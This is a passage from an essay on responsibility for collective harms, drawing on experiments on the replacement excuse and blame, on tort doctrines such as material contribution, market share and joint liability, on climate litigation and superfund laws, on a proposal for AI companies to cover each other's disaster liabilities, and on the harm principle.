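In cases of pre-emption, people can justify themselves by saying "if I don't do it, someone else will", which economists call the replacement excuse. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former chief financial officer of Enron, who went to prison for helping to conceal the company's losses. He said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that this did not excuse him.

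Competitive markets seem to let everyone use the excuse that someone else would have done the harm anyway. In 2013 Falk and Szech published an experiment in which a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. Of 36 sellers, 26 (72%) accepted €10 or less, compared with 46% of people deciding alone. The comparison group had 57 killings among 124 people, the same as in the later experiment, so the two may not be independent. Either trader could save the mouse by refusing (joint necessity), so that excuse cannot explain why more sellers than lone deciders accepted the money. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) describes a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, where a seller who refused left the buyers free to deal with someone else.

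Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, traced the gap to repetition. Falk and Szech's traders had bargained for ten rounds, while the people deciding alone had chosen once. In Zurich, Bartling and colleagues varied trading and repetition separately. Subjects could take a share of 20 Swiss francs or let a charity have 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows how many were willing to accept 10 francs or less at least once.

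| | One person decides | Two people bargain |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| Ten rounds | 69.4% | 74.5% |

Bargaining made no significant difference in either row. Part of the rise over ten rounds comes from counting each person's least generous choice. Using each person's median choice instead lowers the shares in the second row to 57.1% and 56.6%.

Neither trader in these pairs could be replaced, so the result does not show what happens when a competitor is waiting to take someone's place. Bartling and Özdemir tested this in *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (2023). The 2017 working paper of the same title reported that when a social norm condemned the selfish act, people did not use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, but when no norm existed, they were more inclined to act selfishly. The published version concludes only that the data are consistent with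 a clear norm limiting the excuse.

Other evidence suggests that norms may not be enough. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) describes a 2024 market experiment by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman in which the replacement excuse completely eroded moral behaviour, even though the traders agreed that a norm condemned what they were doing.

Danzer and Holzmann also ran their own experiment with 2,369 people in Germany and have published preliminary results. Participants chose between a cheaper product with higher emissions and a more expensive one with lower emissions, such as a flight or a train from Munich to Paris. Some also read that the flight would leave anyway and that someone else might take the seat. This raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points over a control group that read no message. A similar message raised the share choosing an ordinary T-shirt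 over an organic one by 5.4 points, though the evidence for that effect is weaker. It had no clear effect on the choice between imported and local apples. A different message, that the seat or product might go to waste, had larger effects of 12.1 points for the flight, 11.5 for the T-shirt and 7.9 for the apples.

The replacement message worked even though it was irrelevant to the real stakes. For a randomly chosen fifth of participants, the researchers carried out one of the three choices, either paying the person the price difference or funding an equivalent cut in emissions. Nobody else's choice affected that payment. Besides informing people that they have little influence, the excuse may therefore make a selfish choice feel more acceptable even when they have complete control over the result.

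### Punishing the deciding vote

People who suffer from a group's decision may judge its members differently from how the members judge themselves. Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy (2014), in *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting*, put 144 students in Zurich into groups of six. Three members voted in turn, by simple majority, on how to divide 30 points. An equal split gave everyone 5 points, and an unequal one gave each voter 9 and each of the three non-voters 1. One of the non-voters could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the voters. These are the average punishments when the unequal split won:

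| Votes, in order | First voter | Second voter | Third voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal, unequal, unequal | 1.50 | 1.85 | 0.86 |
| Unequal, unequal, equal | 1.86 | 1.92 | 0.26 |
| Unequal, equal, unequal | 1.68 | 0.07 | 2.39 |
| Equal, unequal, unequal | 0.11 | 1.83 | 2.33 |

On average, the voter who completed the majority for the unequal split lost 2.12 points, a voter who had supported it earlier lost 1.72, and a third voter who joined an existing majority lost 0.86.

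The researchers call the voter who completed the majority "pivotal", but a pivotal vote in this sense is different from a necessary one. In the last three rows, both votes for the unequal split were necessary, yet in two of those rows the later voter lost noticeably more. In the first row no vote was necessary, and the first two voters still lost almost as much as in the second row. The non-voters seem to have punished people for settling the matter, and to have cared little whether the result would have been the same without their votes.

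Intention mattered more than casting the vote that completed the majority. Whether someone had voted for the unequal split while the result was still open accounted for 25% of the variation in punishment, compared with 12% for whether they had completed the majority. First voters who chose the unequal split but lost to two votes for the equal split were still punished by 1.33 points on average.

Some voters tried to avoid the blame. Forty-three voters always chose the unequal split when they had the deciding last vote. But nine of them voted for the equal split when they were second and the first voter had chosen the unequal one, which left the decision to the third. Second voters who did this earned more, averaging 7.75 points compared with 7.10 for those who completed the majority for the unequal split.

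### Blame in losing teams

Psychologists have tested whether blame follows Chockler and Halpern's 1/(k + 1). In *Spreading the blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2009) had people play a counting game with three computer players and judge how responsible each player was for the team's result. The judgments correlated strongly with the formula. But in one version where every player had to succeed, the formula gave the same answers as dividing the blame equally among those who failed.

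*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) describes a team of four, A, B, C and D, that wins if C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does. In the second experiment, 61 psychology students in London rated from 0 to 10 how much A was to blame when the team lost. A had failed in every case they rated.

| Who succeeded | Changes needed to make A's failure necessary (k) | 1/(k + 1) | Average blame for A |
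|---|---|---|---|
| B only | 3 | 1/4 | 3.69 |
| Nobody | 2 | 1/3 | 5.75 |
| C only | 1 | 1/2 | 6.00 |
| C and D | 0 | 1 | 6.95 |

The formula orders the four cases correctly, although the difference between 5.75 and 6.00 is too small to be reliable. Equal division does worse. It predicts the same rise in A's blame whether B or C succeeds, because three people share the blame either way, but the students blamed A much less when B succeeded. An earlier experiment with 83 students in Jerusalem produced the same pattern.

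The formula predicts the amounts of blame poorly. It implies that A should get four times as much blame in the last row as in the first, but the students gave less than twice as much. A strict test of necessity fits even worse, since it would assign A no blame in the first three rows. When everyone failed, the students also blamed C and D more than A and B, although k is 2 for all four.

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, explain this by adding a second factor, how important a person seems to the group before anyone acts. The group needs both C and D to win, but only one of A and B. The same factor could affect blame for pollution if people expect more of a large plant that could save a fishery alone than of small plants that could save it only together. But a player who fails at a game has not chosen to hurt anyone, so the ratings may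 be a poor guide to how people blame deliberate polluters.

### Dividing a decision among many people

The experiments suggest that it is risky to divide a decision among several people when any one of them can push it towards harm. Dividing it gives the harm more chances to happen and weakens each person's reason to refuse. Falk and colleagues give the example of a citizen who wants to bribe someone for a permit and needs only one corrupt official. An honest official who expects a colleague to take the bribe may see little point in refusing it. If every official had to approve the permit, any one of them could stop it by refusing.

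Group size also matters. Falk and colleagues used their estimates to predict where behaviour would settle if people had enough experience to judge their influence correctly. In groups of eight, almost everyone who decides based on consequences would choose to kill the mice. In groups of three, there is also an equilibrium in which only 14% do, because each member has a good enough chance of saving the mice. These predictions come from a model of students' choices over €10, and the students had no business at stake and faced no regulator.

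The researchers recommend that organisations assign responsibility for decisions to individual members instead of spreading it across a group. The voting experiment suggests doing this before anyone votes. If blame falls mainly on whoever casts the deciding vote, members can escape some of it by leaving that vote to someone else.

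## How courts treat small contributors

If the town sues over the dead fishery, a court must decide which owners are liable and how much each owes. English and American courts usually apply the but-for test, which requires the claimant to prove that the harm probably would not have happened without the defendant's act. The town could prove this against any of the seventeen owners, but not against any of the twenty.

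Judges have relaxed the test in some kinds of cases, but the claimant normally still has to show that the defendant broke a legal duty. These exceptions would therefore rarely help the town against an owner whose discharge was lawful.

### Material contribution

In *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956), the House of Lords considered the case of a steelworker who breathed silica dust for eight years in a foundry in Leith and developed the lung disease pneumoconiosis. Some of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and the foundry was not at fault for it because nobody then knew how to contain it. The rest came from grinding machines whose extraction ducts the foundry had allowed to clog, in breach of factory regulations.

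The lower courts had required the foundry to prove that the grinder dust did not cause the disease. Lord Reid held that the worker had to prove that it "caused or materially contributed to" the disease, but found that he had done so. Any contribution counts as material unless it is too small for the law to take into account (de minimis). In *McGhee v National Coal Board*, the House of Lords later explained that the grinder dust was not enough to cause the disease by itself, and that the worker won because the dust had contributed to it.

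The foundry paid the full £2,000, but it had never argued that it should pay less. The UK Supreme Court noted in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) that later courts have made each defendant pay only for its share of the harm when a disease is "divisible", meaning that its severity depends on the dose.

Foster (2023) argues in *'Material contribution' should be seen as an example of the 'but for'* that this rule does not depart from the ordinary test. That is plausible for a disease that worsens with every dose, since the steelworker would presumably have been less ill without the grinder dust. It is harder to accept for a harm that happens all at once, such as the collapse on the twenty-factory shore.

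The contributions need not happen at the same time. According to Counsel's *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board*, the Privy Council applied the rule to a patient whose sepsis had already begun when the hospital's negligence added to it.

### Causes that were each enough

Suppose two plants each discharge 100 tonnes into the lake in the same week. Either discharge alone would have destroyed the fishery, so neither plant caused the loss under the but-for test. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American liability law, rejects that result. Sebok (2024) explains that two wrongful acts amount to a completed tort if they cause an injury simultaneously and each was sufficient to cause it. Sebok adds in *Damages* that the Restatement's volume on remedies makes both wrongdoers liable for all or part of the loss.

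This doesn't yet cover the twenty owners, because 6 tonnes alone would not have killed the fish. The Restatement also uses the concept of a causal set, which resembles the NESS test. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects that courts could then find causation where an act was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm, as is the case for each of the twenty owners. Weigand considers this result unacceptable, but it is less odd than concluding, under the but-for test, that none of them caused the collapse.

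American courts take different approaches. Garmisa (2021) reports that the highest court in Massachusetts chose the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

### Increasing the risk

Mesothelioma is a fatal cancer that almost always comes from inhaling asbestos, usually several decades earlier. A single fibre may be enough to start it, and further exposure doesn't make it worse. A worker who breathed asbestos at several firms therefore cannot show which firm's dust caused the cancer, or even that any particular firm's dust probably did.

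In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords let workers with mesothelioma sue any employer that had wrongly exposed them to asbestos and so materially increased their risk. Lord Bingham accepted that this could be unjust to a firm that had not caused the disease, but thought it much more unjust to leave the worker with nothing. He also pointed out that, under the but-for test, a firm could escape all mesothelioma claims by hiring only people whom earlier employers had exposed.

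The judges limited the exception to cases where the other possible causes worked in the same way as the defendant's. The claim in an earlier case would still fail, because the hospital's negligent use of oxygen was one of five quite different possible causes of a premature baby's blindness.

*Fairchild* did not settle how much each employer should pay. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords decided, with Lord Rodger dissenting, that each should pay in proportion to the risk it had created. Lord Hoffmann treated the risk itself as the damage. The disease is indivisible, but people can be responsible for different shares of a risk, just as someone with a book of raffle tickets has a larger chance of winning than someone with one. He thought that a person who definitely caused a harm should not owe less because someone else caused it too, but that this reasoning doesn't extend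 to a person who only may have caused it.

Parliament reversed the result for mesothelioma within months. Under the Compensation Act 2006, every employer liable for wrongly exposing the victim is liable for all of the damage. In *Sienkiewicz*, this made a small contributor liable in full. Enid Costello had worked at a factory where light exposure to asbestos raised her risk of mesothelioma from 24 cases per million, the level from ordinary outdoor air, to 28.39 per million. Given this 18% increase, the chance that the factory's asbestos caused her disease was about 15% (4.39 divided by 28.39). The company argued that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled her risk, because only then would it be more likely than not to have caused the disease. The UK Supreme Court rejected the argument.

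Lord Phillips observed of *Barker* that if judges can calculate a firm's share of the risk, they can also calculate the probability that the firm caused the disease. He asked why the firm should not win under the ordinary standard of proof when that probability is small. The best answer is probably Lord Bingham's, that under this standard a worker whom ten firms had exposed equally would lose to all ten.

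Courts still divide damages among defendants for other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), six employers had exposed a man to asbestos, and he died of lung cancer. The trial judge ordered each employer to pay in proportion to how much it had increased the man's risk, and the Court of Appeal upheld the order.

### Market share

All six employers in *Heneghan* had at least exposed the man who became ill. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed claims against companies that might have had no contact with the victim. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken.

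An older California rule covered victims who could not identify the wrongdoer. When two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man and one pellet hit his eye, each hunter was liable unless he could prove that the shot was not his. Both possible culprits were in court in that case, but Sindell's appeal involved only five of 200 companies, and perhaps none of the five had made the pills.

The court required a claimant to sue the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES that her mother might have taken. Each maker then pays its market share of the damages unless it proves that it could not have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born. Later, in *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb*, the Supreme Court of California decided that a single maker with 10% of national sales did not have a substantial share.

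The rule makes more sense across many claims than in one. If a thousand women each lose $1 million and a company made 10% of the pills, it pays each woman $100,000, or $100 million in total. Its pills probably injured about a hundred of the women, whose losses also total $100 million. Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company would pay a woman it had very probably not injured. That is true of nearly every payment, but the company's total liability roughly matches the harm it caused.

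### Who bears the missing shares

These doctrines differ in what they require of the claimant and how much they make each defendant pay:

| Doctrine | What the claimant must prove about a defendant | What that defendant owes |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | The harm probably would not have happened without its act | The whole of an indivisible loss |
| Material contribution | Its breach added more than a trivial amount to the cause | Its share if the harm is divisible |
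| Independently sufficient causes | Its act alone was enough for the harm | All or part of the loss |
| Increased risk | Its breach materially increased the risk | Its share of the risk, or the whole loss for mesothelioma |
| Market share | It made the same product, and the makers in court sold a substantial share | Its market share of the loss |

Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the whole loss from any one defendant, who can then ask the others to contribute. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The difference matters most when some defendants cannot pay.

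One of the claims that the House of Lords decided together with *Barker* involved a Mr Patterson, whom four employers had exposed to asbestos. Two had become insolvent, as had their insurers, and they accounted for 83.22% of the period of exposure. The two solvent firms had roughly equal shares of the rest, or about 8.39% each. If the damages were £200,000, the two rules would give these results:

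| | Joint and several liability | Proportionate liability |
|---|---|---|
| First solvent firm pays | £100,000 | £16,780 |
| Second solvent firm pays | £100,000 | £16,780 |
| Family receives | £200,000 | £33,560 |
| Family goes without | £0 | £166,440 |

The first column assumes that whichever firm pays the family recovers half from the other. Each solvent firm then pays about six times its share, because the two also cover the insolvent firms' shares. Some American states protect small contributors from this. In Ohio, for example, only a defendant responsible for more than half of the wrongful conduct can be jointly and severally liable for economic losses, so a claimant in Patterson's position would recover only the solvent firms' small shares. Under the same rule, the town on the twenty-factory shore, where each owner is responsible for 5%, would bear the share of every owner who went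 bankrupt.

Even a fair share is hard to define when thousands of people contribute to a harm. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a victim of child sexual abuse sought payment for all her losses from one man who had possessed images of the abuse. In an opinion quoted by Courthouse News, Justice Kennedy objected that this would make the man liable for the acts of perhaps tens of thousands of people, most of whom he had never met. The Supreme Court told trial judges to set an amount that fits the offender's "relative role in the causal process".

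The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS single possessor of child porn can't be ordered to pay restitution* (2014) lists factors that judges may consider when setting restitution, including how many contributors the courts have already convicted, how many more they are likely to convict, and how many offenders there are in total. Payments can differ greatly depending on which number a judge uses. If 10,000 people contributed and courts will convict 100 of them, dividing the loss among the convicted offenders makes each liable for 1% and compensates the victim in full. Dividing it among all the contributors makes each liable for 0.01%, and the victim receives 1% of the loss.

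### Small shares in climate cases

Governments and companies that emit greenhouse gases often argue that their share is too small to matter. Four courts have considered versions of this argument, though they were answering different legal questions.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), several US states challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency argued that its refusal contributed too little to climate change for the states to have a right to sue. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. US cars and other transport produced about 6% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and the majority held that a step can be worth taking even if it only slows the problem. The agency had to reconsider, and in 2009 it found that greenhouse gases endanger public health. It withdrew that finding in February 2026 (Rothschild 2026,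 *State Climate Superfunds*).

The European Court of Human Rights went further in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), a case brought by an association of older Swiss women. The court was not persuaded that one country's efforts are too small to matter. It also said that the women did not need to satisfy the but-for test. It was enough that the government had failed to take reasonable measures that had a real prospect of reducing the harm. This resembles Nefsky's view that an act can help even if it makes no difference by itself. The court found that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, but let the government choose the remedy.

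In *Lliuya v. RWE*, filed in 2015, the Peruvian farmer and mountain guide Saúl Luciano Lliuya sued the German power company RWE for 0.47% of the cost of protecting his town from the swollen glacial lake above it. That percentage matched an estimate of RWE's share of global industrial emissions. A court in Essen dismissed the claim because so many emitters had contributed that it could not trace the danger to RWE. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm accepted that a large emitter can in principle be liable for its share of such a danger, even on another continent. Lliuya still lost, because the court put the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at about 1%.

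In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave a non-binding advisory opinion on states' obligations on climate change. It said that a state can be responsible for its own breach of international law even though many others have contributed to the harm. A country seeking compensation would still have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its losses. The judges thought this link harder to prove than in cases of local pollution, but not impossible.

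All four courts refused to treat a small share as a complete defence, but none ordered an emitter to pay for climate damage. The successful cases were about what governments must do in future, and a claimant in such a case doesn't have to trace a particular loss to a particular emitter.

### Tracing heat to particular companies

Climate scientists have tried to supply that missing link. In 2025 Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin estimated how much economic damage individual fossil-fuel companies had done through extreme heat. They counted the emissions from burning each company's products as well as from its own operations, and worked in three steps:

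1. They used a climate model to calculate global temperatures with and without the company's emissions.
2. They translated the difference into how much hotter the hottest days had become in each region.
3. They used the past relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to estimate the income each region had lost.

For Chevron, the result was between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion from 1991 to 2020. For all 111 companies studied, it was about $28 trillion.

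The comparison in the first step is a but-for test. A large company's emissions meet it because heat damage increases gradually with emissions, so removing that company's share would remove some of the damage. But the result depends on what would have replaced those emissions. The estimate assumes that no other producer would have replaced Chevron's oil if Chevron had left it in the ground, though others would probably have sold some of the missing fuel. The estimate also attributes to the producer emissions that could equally be attributed to a driver or a power station.

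In another 2025 study, Yann Quilcaille and colleagues examined 213 heatwaves between 2000 and 2023 and the emissions of 180 fossil-fuel and cement producers. They found that about a quarter of the heatwaves would have been virtually impossible without climate change, and that each producer's emissions were enough to make between 16 and 53 of those heatwaves possible, depending on the producer.

The 16 heatwaves counted for the smallest producer are also counted for larger ones, because larger producers' emissions could have made the same heatwaves possible. The 180 counts therefore add up to far more than the 213 heatwaves studied. Like Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, they can show that a producer's contribution was significant, but they can't be used to divide the costs among producers.

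### Climate superfund laws

Some American states have passed laws that charge the largest fossil-fuel firms directly, which avoids having to prove causation company by company. Vermont passed the first in May 2024, after floods the previous summer cost the state $153 million. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. Rothschild, who has advised states on drafting such laws, explains that the laws follow earlier hazardous-waste legislation and the principle that polluters should pay for the damage they do. A company may have to pay even if it sold the fuel legally.

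Both laws apply only to companies whose fuels account for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions over a set period. Rothschild says that Vermont set this threshold high enough to reach only the largest and most profitable companies, such as Exxon Mobil and Chevron. It does not mark a point at which emissions start to do harm. A company responsible for 900 million tonnes pays nothing, although it has contributed far more to warming than any household.

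A state that exempts smaller companies must decide who pays for their part of the damage, much as the judges in *Barker* had to decide who covered the insolvent employers' part. Suppose climate change costs a state $10 billion and the companies above the cut-off produced 70% of the emissions. If they pay only for their own emissions, taxpayers must pay the remaining $3 billion. If the state divides the full $10 billion among them, each pays over 40% more than its share.

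Courts may strike down the laws. As of May 2026, business groups, more than twenty Republican state attorneys general and the federal Department of Justice were challenging them. The challengers argued, among other things, that the laws are unfair to companies because they apply retroactively, and that only the federal government may address climate change.

### Making AI companies pay for each other

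An AI developer might one day cause a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Friedman argues in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* that this possibility weakens the developer's reasons to be careful, because once it is bankrupt, the victims bear any further losses. He compares the possible scale to the COVID-19 pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion.

Friedman proposes that the other leading AI companies collectively pay whatever the responsible company cannot. Each would contribute in proportion to its riskiness, which regulators could estimate from measures such as computing power and revenue from AI products. If a disaster cost $100 billion and the company that caused it could pay only $40 billion, three rivals with risk shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would pay $30 billion, $18 billion and $12 billion. Friedman bases the proposal on the associations through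 which American insurers cover a failed competitor's policies. Friedman hopes that companies would then watch each other, share safety techniques and have less reason to cut corners in a race.

None of the doctrines above would make the three rivals liable. Their acts were not necessary for the disaster, did not contribute to it and did not increase the risk that this particular system would cause it. Even in *Sindell*, each company was liable only because its own pills might have caused the injury, and the Supreme Court of California refused to make manufacturers answer for an entire industry's products. The court did discuss a federal case in which six makers of blasting caps might all have been liable for children's injuries, because they had cooperated on safety through a trade association and so jointly controlled the risk. The federal judge in that case had warned that a rule fair for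 five or ten producers could be unreasonable for countless small ones.

Friedman's plan therefore assumes that belonging to a small group of companies engaged in the same dangerous activity is enough to justify a duty to pay. This is easier to defend if the payment works like an insurance premium, set in advance and implying no blame for the disaster. It also helps if the companies can influence each other's conduct, since otherwise they are paying for risks they cannot reduce.

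The way the plan measures riskiness could undermine its purpose. If regulators looked only at computing power and revenue, a company that spent heavily on safety would owe no less for it, and a small but reckless company would owe very little.

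## Whether the law may restrict people whose own acts are harmless

Courts usually decide who must pay after a harm has happened. A legislature can act earlier, by limiting what every factory on the shore may discharge. An owner might object to such a law as follows:

1. The law may restrict only conduct that harms other people.
2. This owner's discharge harms nobody.
3. Therefore the law may not restrict this owner's discharge.

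If the argument works for one of the twenty owners, it works for all of them, and the law can do nothing to save the fishery.

### Whether the discharge is harmless

The second premise is false on the seventeen-factory shore, where each owner could save the fishery by stopping. It is often doubtful in January too, when an owner may be taking a real risk of causing the collapse. John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) is the usual source of the first premise, allowed the law to act against a risk of harm as well as harm.

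When all twenty owners are certain to discharge, whether each one does harm depends on how harm is defined. No single discharge makes the outcome worse, but each is a cause of the collapse under the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test. On a shore with only five factories, each discharge is harmless under any definition.

The number of factories operating changes from year to year, but a legislature has to write one rule for all those years, so it can't exempt an owner only in the years when that owner's waste makes no difference. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* points out that even people who would restrict only harmful conduct may have to let the law prohibit a whole type of act, including some harmless instances.

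### Harmful conduct and preventable harm

Mill's harm principle holds that the only good reason to coerce competent adults is "to prevent harm to others". This wording doesn't settle whether the people coerced must be the ones doing the harm. Edwards warns in *Harm Principles* that there are many harm principles, and that objections to "the" harm principle often apply to only some of them. Likewise, an objection to a law that relies on the harm principle may hold under only some versions of it.

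Meylan-Stevenson (2025), in *Liberty, Harm, and Health*, a thesis on air pollution, separates three readings. Here is what they would let the law restrict or require on the lake:

| Reading | A plant whose waste alone destroys the fishery | One of twenty factories that destroy it together | A hotel that discharges nothing but could help monitor the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only conduct that is harmful in itself | Yes | No | No |
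| Also conduct that contributes to a collective harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anything that would prevent harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first premise of the owner's argument is true only on the first reading. Meylan-Stevenson defends the third reading, which the philosopher David Lyons proposed in 1979. Mill thought the law could compel people to testify in court, even though a witness who stays silent did not commit the crime. Under the third reading, the law may also punish someone who refuses to pass a nearby EpiPen to a stranger in anaphylactic shock.

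Other remarks by Mill count against the first reading. He wanted tougher action against people who receive stolen goods, because without them nobody could make a living from theft. In 1870 he told a Royal Commission that it was wrong to single out prostitutes for compulsory medical examination and ignore their clients. Mark Tunick takes this as evidence that Mill would restrict only the immediate cause of a harm, in this case the client who infects an innocent person. But *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* notes that Mill was willing to have both prostitutes and clients examined.

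A drawback of the third reading is that the law could compel anyone able to help. Meylan-Stevenson therefore treats demands on people like the hotel's owner as a last resort, after the state has tried restricting those who cause or contribute to the harm.

The law can restrict the twenty factories even if the dispute over the hotel is unresolved, because the second reading already covers them. The first reading has an absurd result if an act counts as harmful only when it makes the outcome worse. If an eighteenth factory opened on the seventeen-factory shore, the law would lose its power over every owner, even though the lake would be dirtier.

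### Feinberg's allocations

Even if the law may restrict contributors, the harm principle doesn't determine which of them should cut back or by how much. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg took up this problem in *Harm to Others* (1984). He used the term "accumulative harm" for collective harms that no single act is enough to cause, such as the harm from car exhaust. The losses from banning every car would far outweigh the benefits.

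Feinberg argues that the legislature should decide how large a total is tolerable and allocate permitted amounts among the contributors. Exceeding one's allocation then becomes the wrong that the law may prevent. Before the allocation, there may be no fact about which drivers or factories are emitting too much.

Suppose a legislature allocates 4.9 tonnes to each of the twenty factories, for a total of 98. If one owner keeps discharging 6 tonnes, the total is 99.1 and the fishery survives. If a second owner does the same, the total rises to 100.2 and the fishery collapses. On Feinberg's approach, the first owner has already done wrong, although the extra 1.1 tonnes have killed nothing.

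Victims' rights are enough to justify stopping pollution that has only one source. But Kernohan argues in *Rights against Polluters* that the leading theories of rights cannot justify protecting people from harms that are both public and accumulative. He concludes that pollution rules should instead aim to prevent harm to people's interests.

This is awkward for Feinberg because he thinks a setback to someone's interests counts as harm under the harm principle only if it also wrongs them. The wrong he identifies, an owner's violation of the anglers' rights, exists only after the legislature has made an allocation, so it is unclear what harm entitles the legislature to make one.

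One reply is to drop the requirement that harm involve a violated right. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* argues that Mill never imposed it. In *On Liberty*, respecting other people's rights is the first of two duties. The second is to bear one's share, "to be fixed on some equitable principle", of the burdens of protecting society and its members from injury. An allocation of waste can be seen as fixing those shares. On this view, the threat to the anglers' interests justifies the allocation, and the allocation determines who breaks the rules.

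The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, offers another reply. He holds that a person can harm others by failing in a duty to them, even without leaving them worse off than before. On this view, an owner who breaches an allocation might harm the anglers, but only if the owner owes the duty to them and they end up worse off than they should be. When one owner discharges 6 tonnes and the rest discharge 4.9 each, the anglers still have their fish. The other nineteen owners, who have cut their waste, have the clearest complaint.

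### Fairness to those who hold back

The other owners complain that the twentieth owner is enjoying a healthy lake at their expense. *Parfit's Moral Arithmetic and the Obligation to Obey the Law* (Klosko, 1990) argues that calculating consequences does not capture complaints like this. It criticizes Christopher McMahon's attempt to extend Parfit's reasoning about elections. McMahon argued that each person should obey the law because there is a very small chance that one more act of disobedience will tip society into anarchy.

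Klosko replies that social order usually breaks down gradually, as a lawn wears away when people keep walking across it. One vote can decide an election, but he thinks one more crossing has no chance of causing even the next visible stage of damage. Kagan would answer that some crossing must take the lawn from one stage to the next, and he seems right. But Klosko's point about fairness still holds, because it applies even when each person is held responsible for an equal share of the total damage.

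He imagines a society of 100,000 people with badly polluted air. Obeying the pollution laws costs each person 2 units of welfare. The damage grows faster than the number of people who disobey:

| People who disobey | Total damage | Damage per person who disobeys | Saving per person who disobeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 30,000 | 400,000 | 13.3 | 2 |
| 40,000 | 800,000 | 20 | 2 |

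By this calculation, disobedience is wrong in the last two rows, which is the correct result. In the first row, though, the thousand people should disobey, since each gains 2 units and does only half a unit of damage. Klosko thinks this is clearly unfair. The other 99,000 people bear the burden of keeping the air clean, and nothing about the thousand entitles them to enjoy it without sharing that burden.

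The calculation also goes wrong when almost everyone disobeys. Klosko applies the same figures to obedience to law in general and supposes that 90,000 people have stopped obeying. The calculation then assigns each of them more than 250 units of damage, which implies that a person must obey even when doing so would achieve almost nothing and leave them vulnerable to others. A principle of fairness can avoid both mistakes. It requires a person to bear a share of a burden that others are bearing, so it hardly applies when almost no one is bearing it.

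Fairness may even justify charging people whose acts are harmless on every account. If four of the twenty owners treat their waste, they spend $80,000 between them, and the other sixteen discharge a safe 96 tonnes. A law could collect $4,000 from each of the twenty to pay for the treatment. It would then charge sixteen people who are damaging nothing, but their waste is harmless only because the other four treat theirs.

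### Coordination and prevention

The twenty owners also need to know which four should treat their waste. Hindriks shows why with a case in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*. A thousand hikers, each with some water to spare, meet a severely dehydrated woman. Seven bottles would certainly save her. The hikers all have to decide at once, so each of them ought to give up a bottle. Now suppose they are wearing numbered T-shirts, and seven of them have the number 7. If everyone can see that the number settles who should give, those seven must hand over their water and the other 993 may keep theirs.

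A law can single out some of the owners, as the T-shirts single out some of the hikers, and it can do so on better grounds, such as whose waste is cheapest to treat. It gives those owners new duties without implying that they were previously more at fault than the rest.

The law can also act to prevent a harm before anyone is to blame for it. In Meylan-Stevenson's example, a cement company follows the rules and tests its equipment carefully, but a hidden defect makes its machinery release too much pollution. The state may step in as soon as inspectors find the defect, without first deciding whether the company is culpable or whether companies can be morally responsible at all. Of these grounds, only prevention could justify a limit on the five-factory shore, since no owner there is yet taking advantage of anyone else's restraint.

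### When an individual's duty begins

Sinnott-Armstrong finds no duty on individuals to cut their own emissions, but he still thinks governments should act on climate change. In his view, a person may drive a gas-guzzling car for fun on Sunday afternoons but should press the government to make such drives illegal.

Hindriks doubts that Sinnott-Armstrong can both excuse the individual driver and claim that individuals must lobby their governments. Sinnott-Armstrong excuses the driver because one drive does not control what happens to the climate. But one citizen's letter or vote does not control what the government does, so the same reasoning would excuse people from political action too. This is a good objection to the claim that individuals must lobby, but not to the claim that governments must act, since a government can change what millions of drivers do.

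Hindriks's own account replaces control with probability. A person has a duty to contribute to a good outcome when three conditions hold:

1. The contribution raises the probability of the outcome by enough.
2. The outcome is likely enough to happen.
3. The person has adequate reason to believe both of these things, and to know what is at stake and what contributing would cost.

How much effort is enough depends on the stakes and on how burdensome the effort is. If a child loses a teddy bear in a shopping centre, strangers who have searched for an hour may go home. If the child is missing instead, they should keep looking, even if the chance of success is just as low.

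If each of the other nineteen owners on the lake discharges with probability 0.85, an owner who stops raises the fishery's chance of survival from 32% to 56%. With $1 million at stake and treatment costing $20,000, that increase would seem to create a duty to stop. If the probability is 0.99, stopping raises the chance from almost zero to about 0.09%, and Hindriks would probably say there is no such duty.

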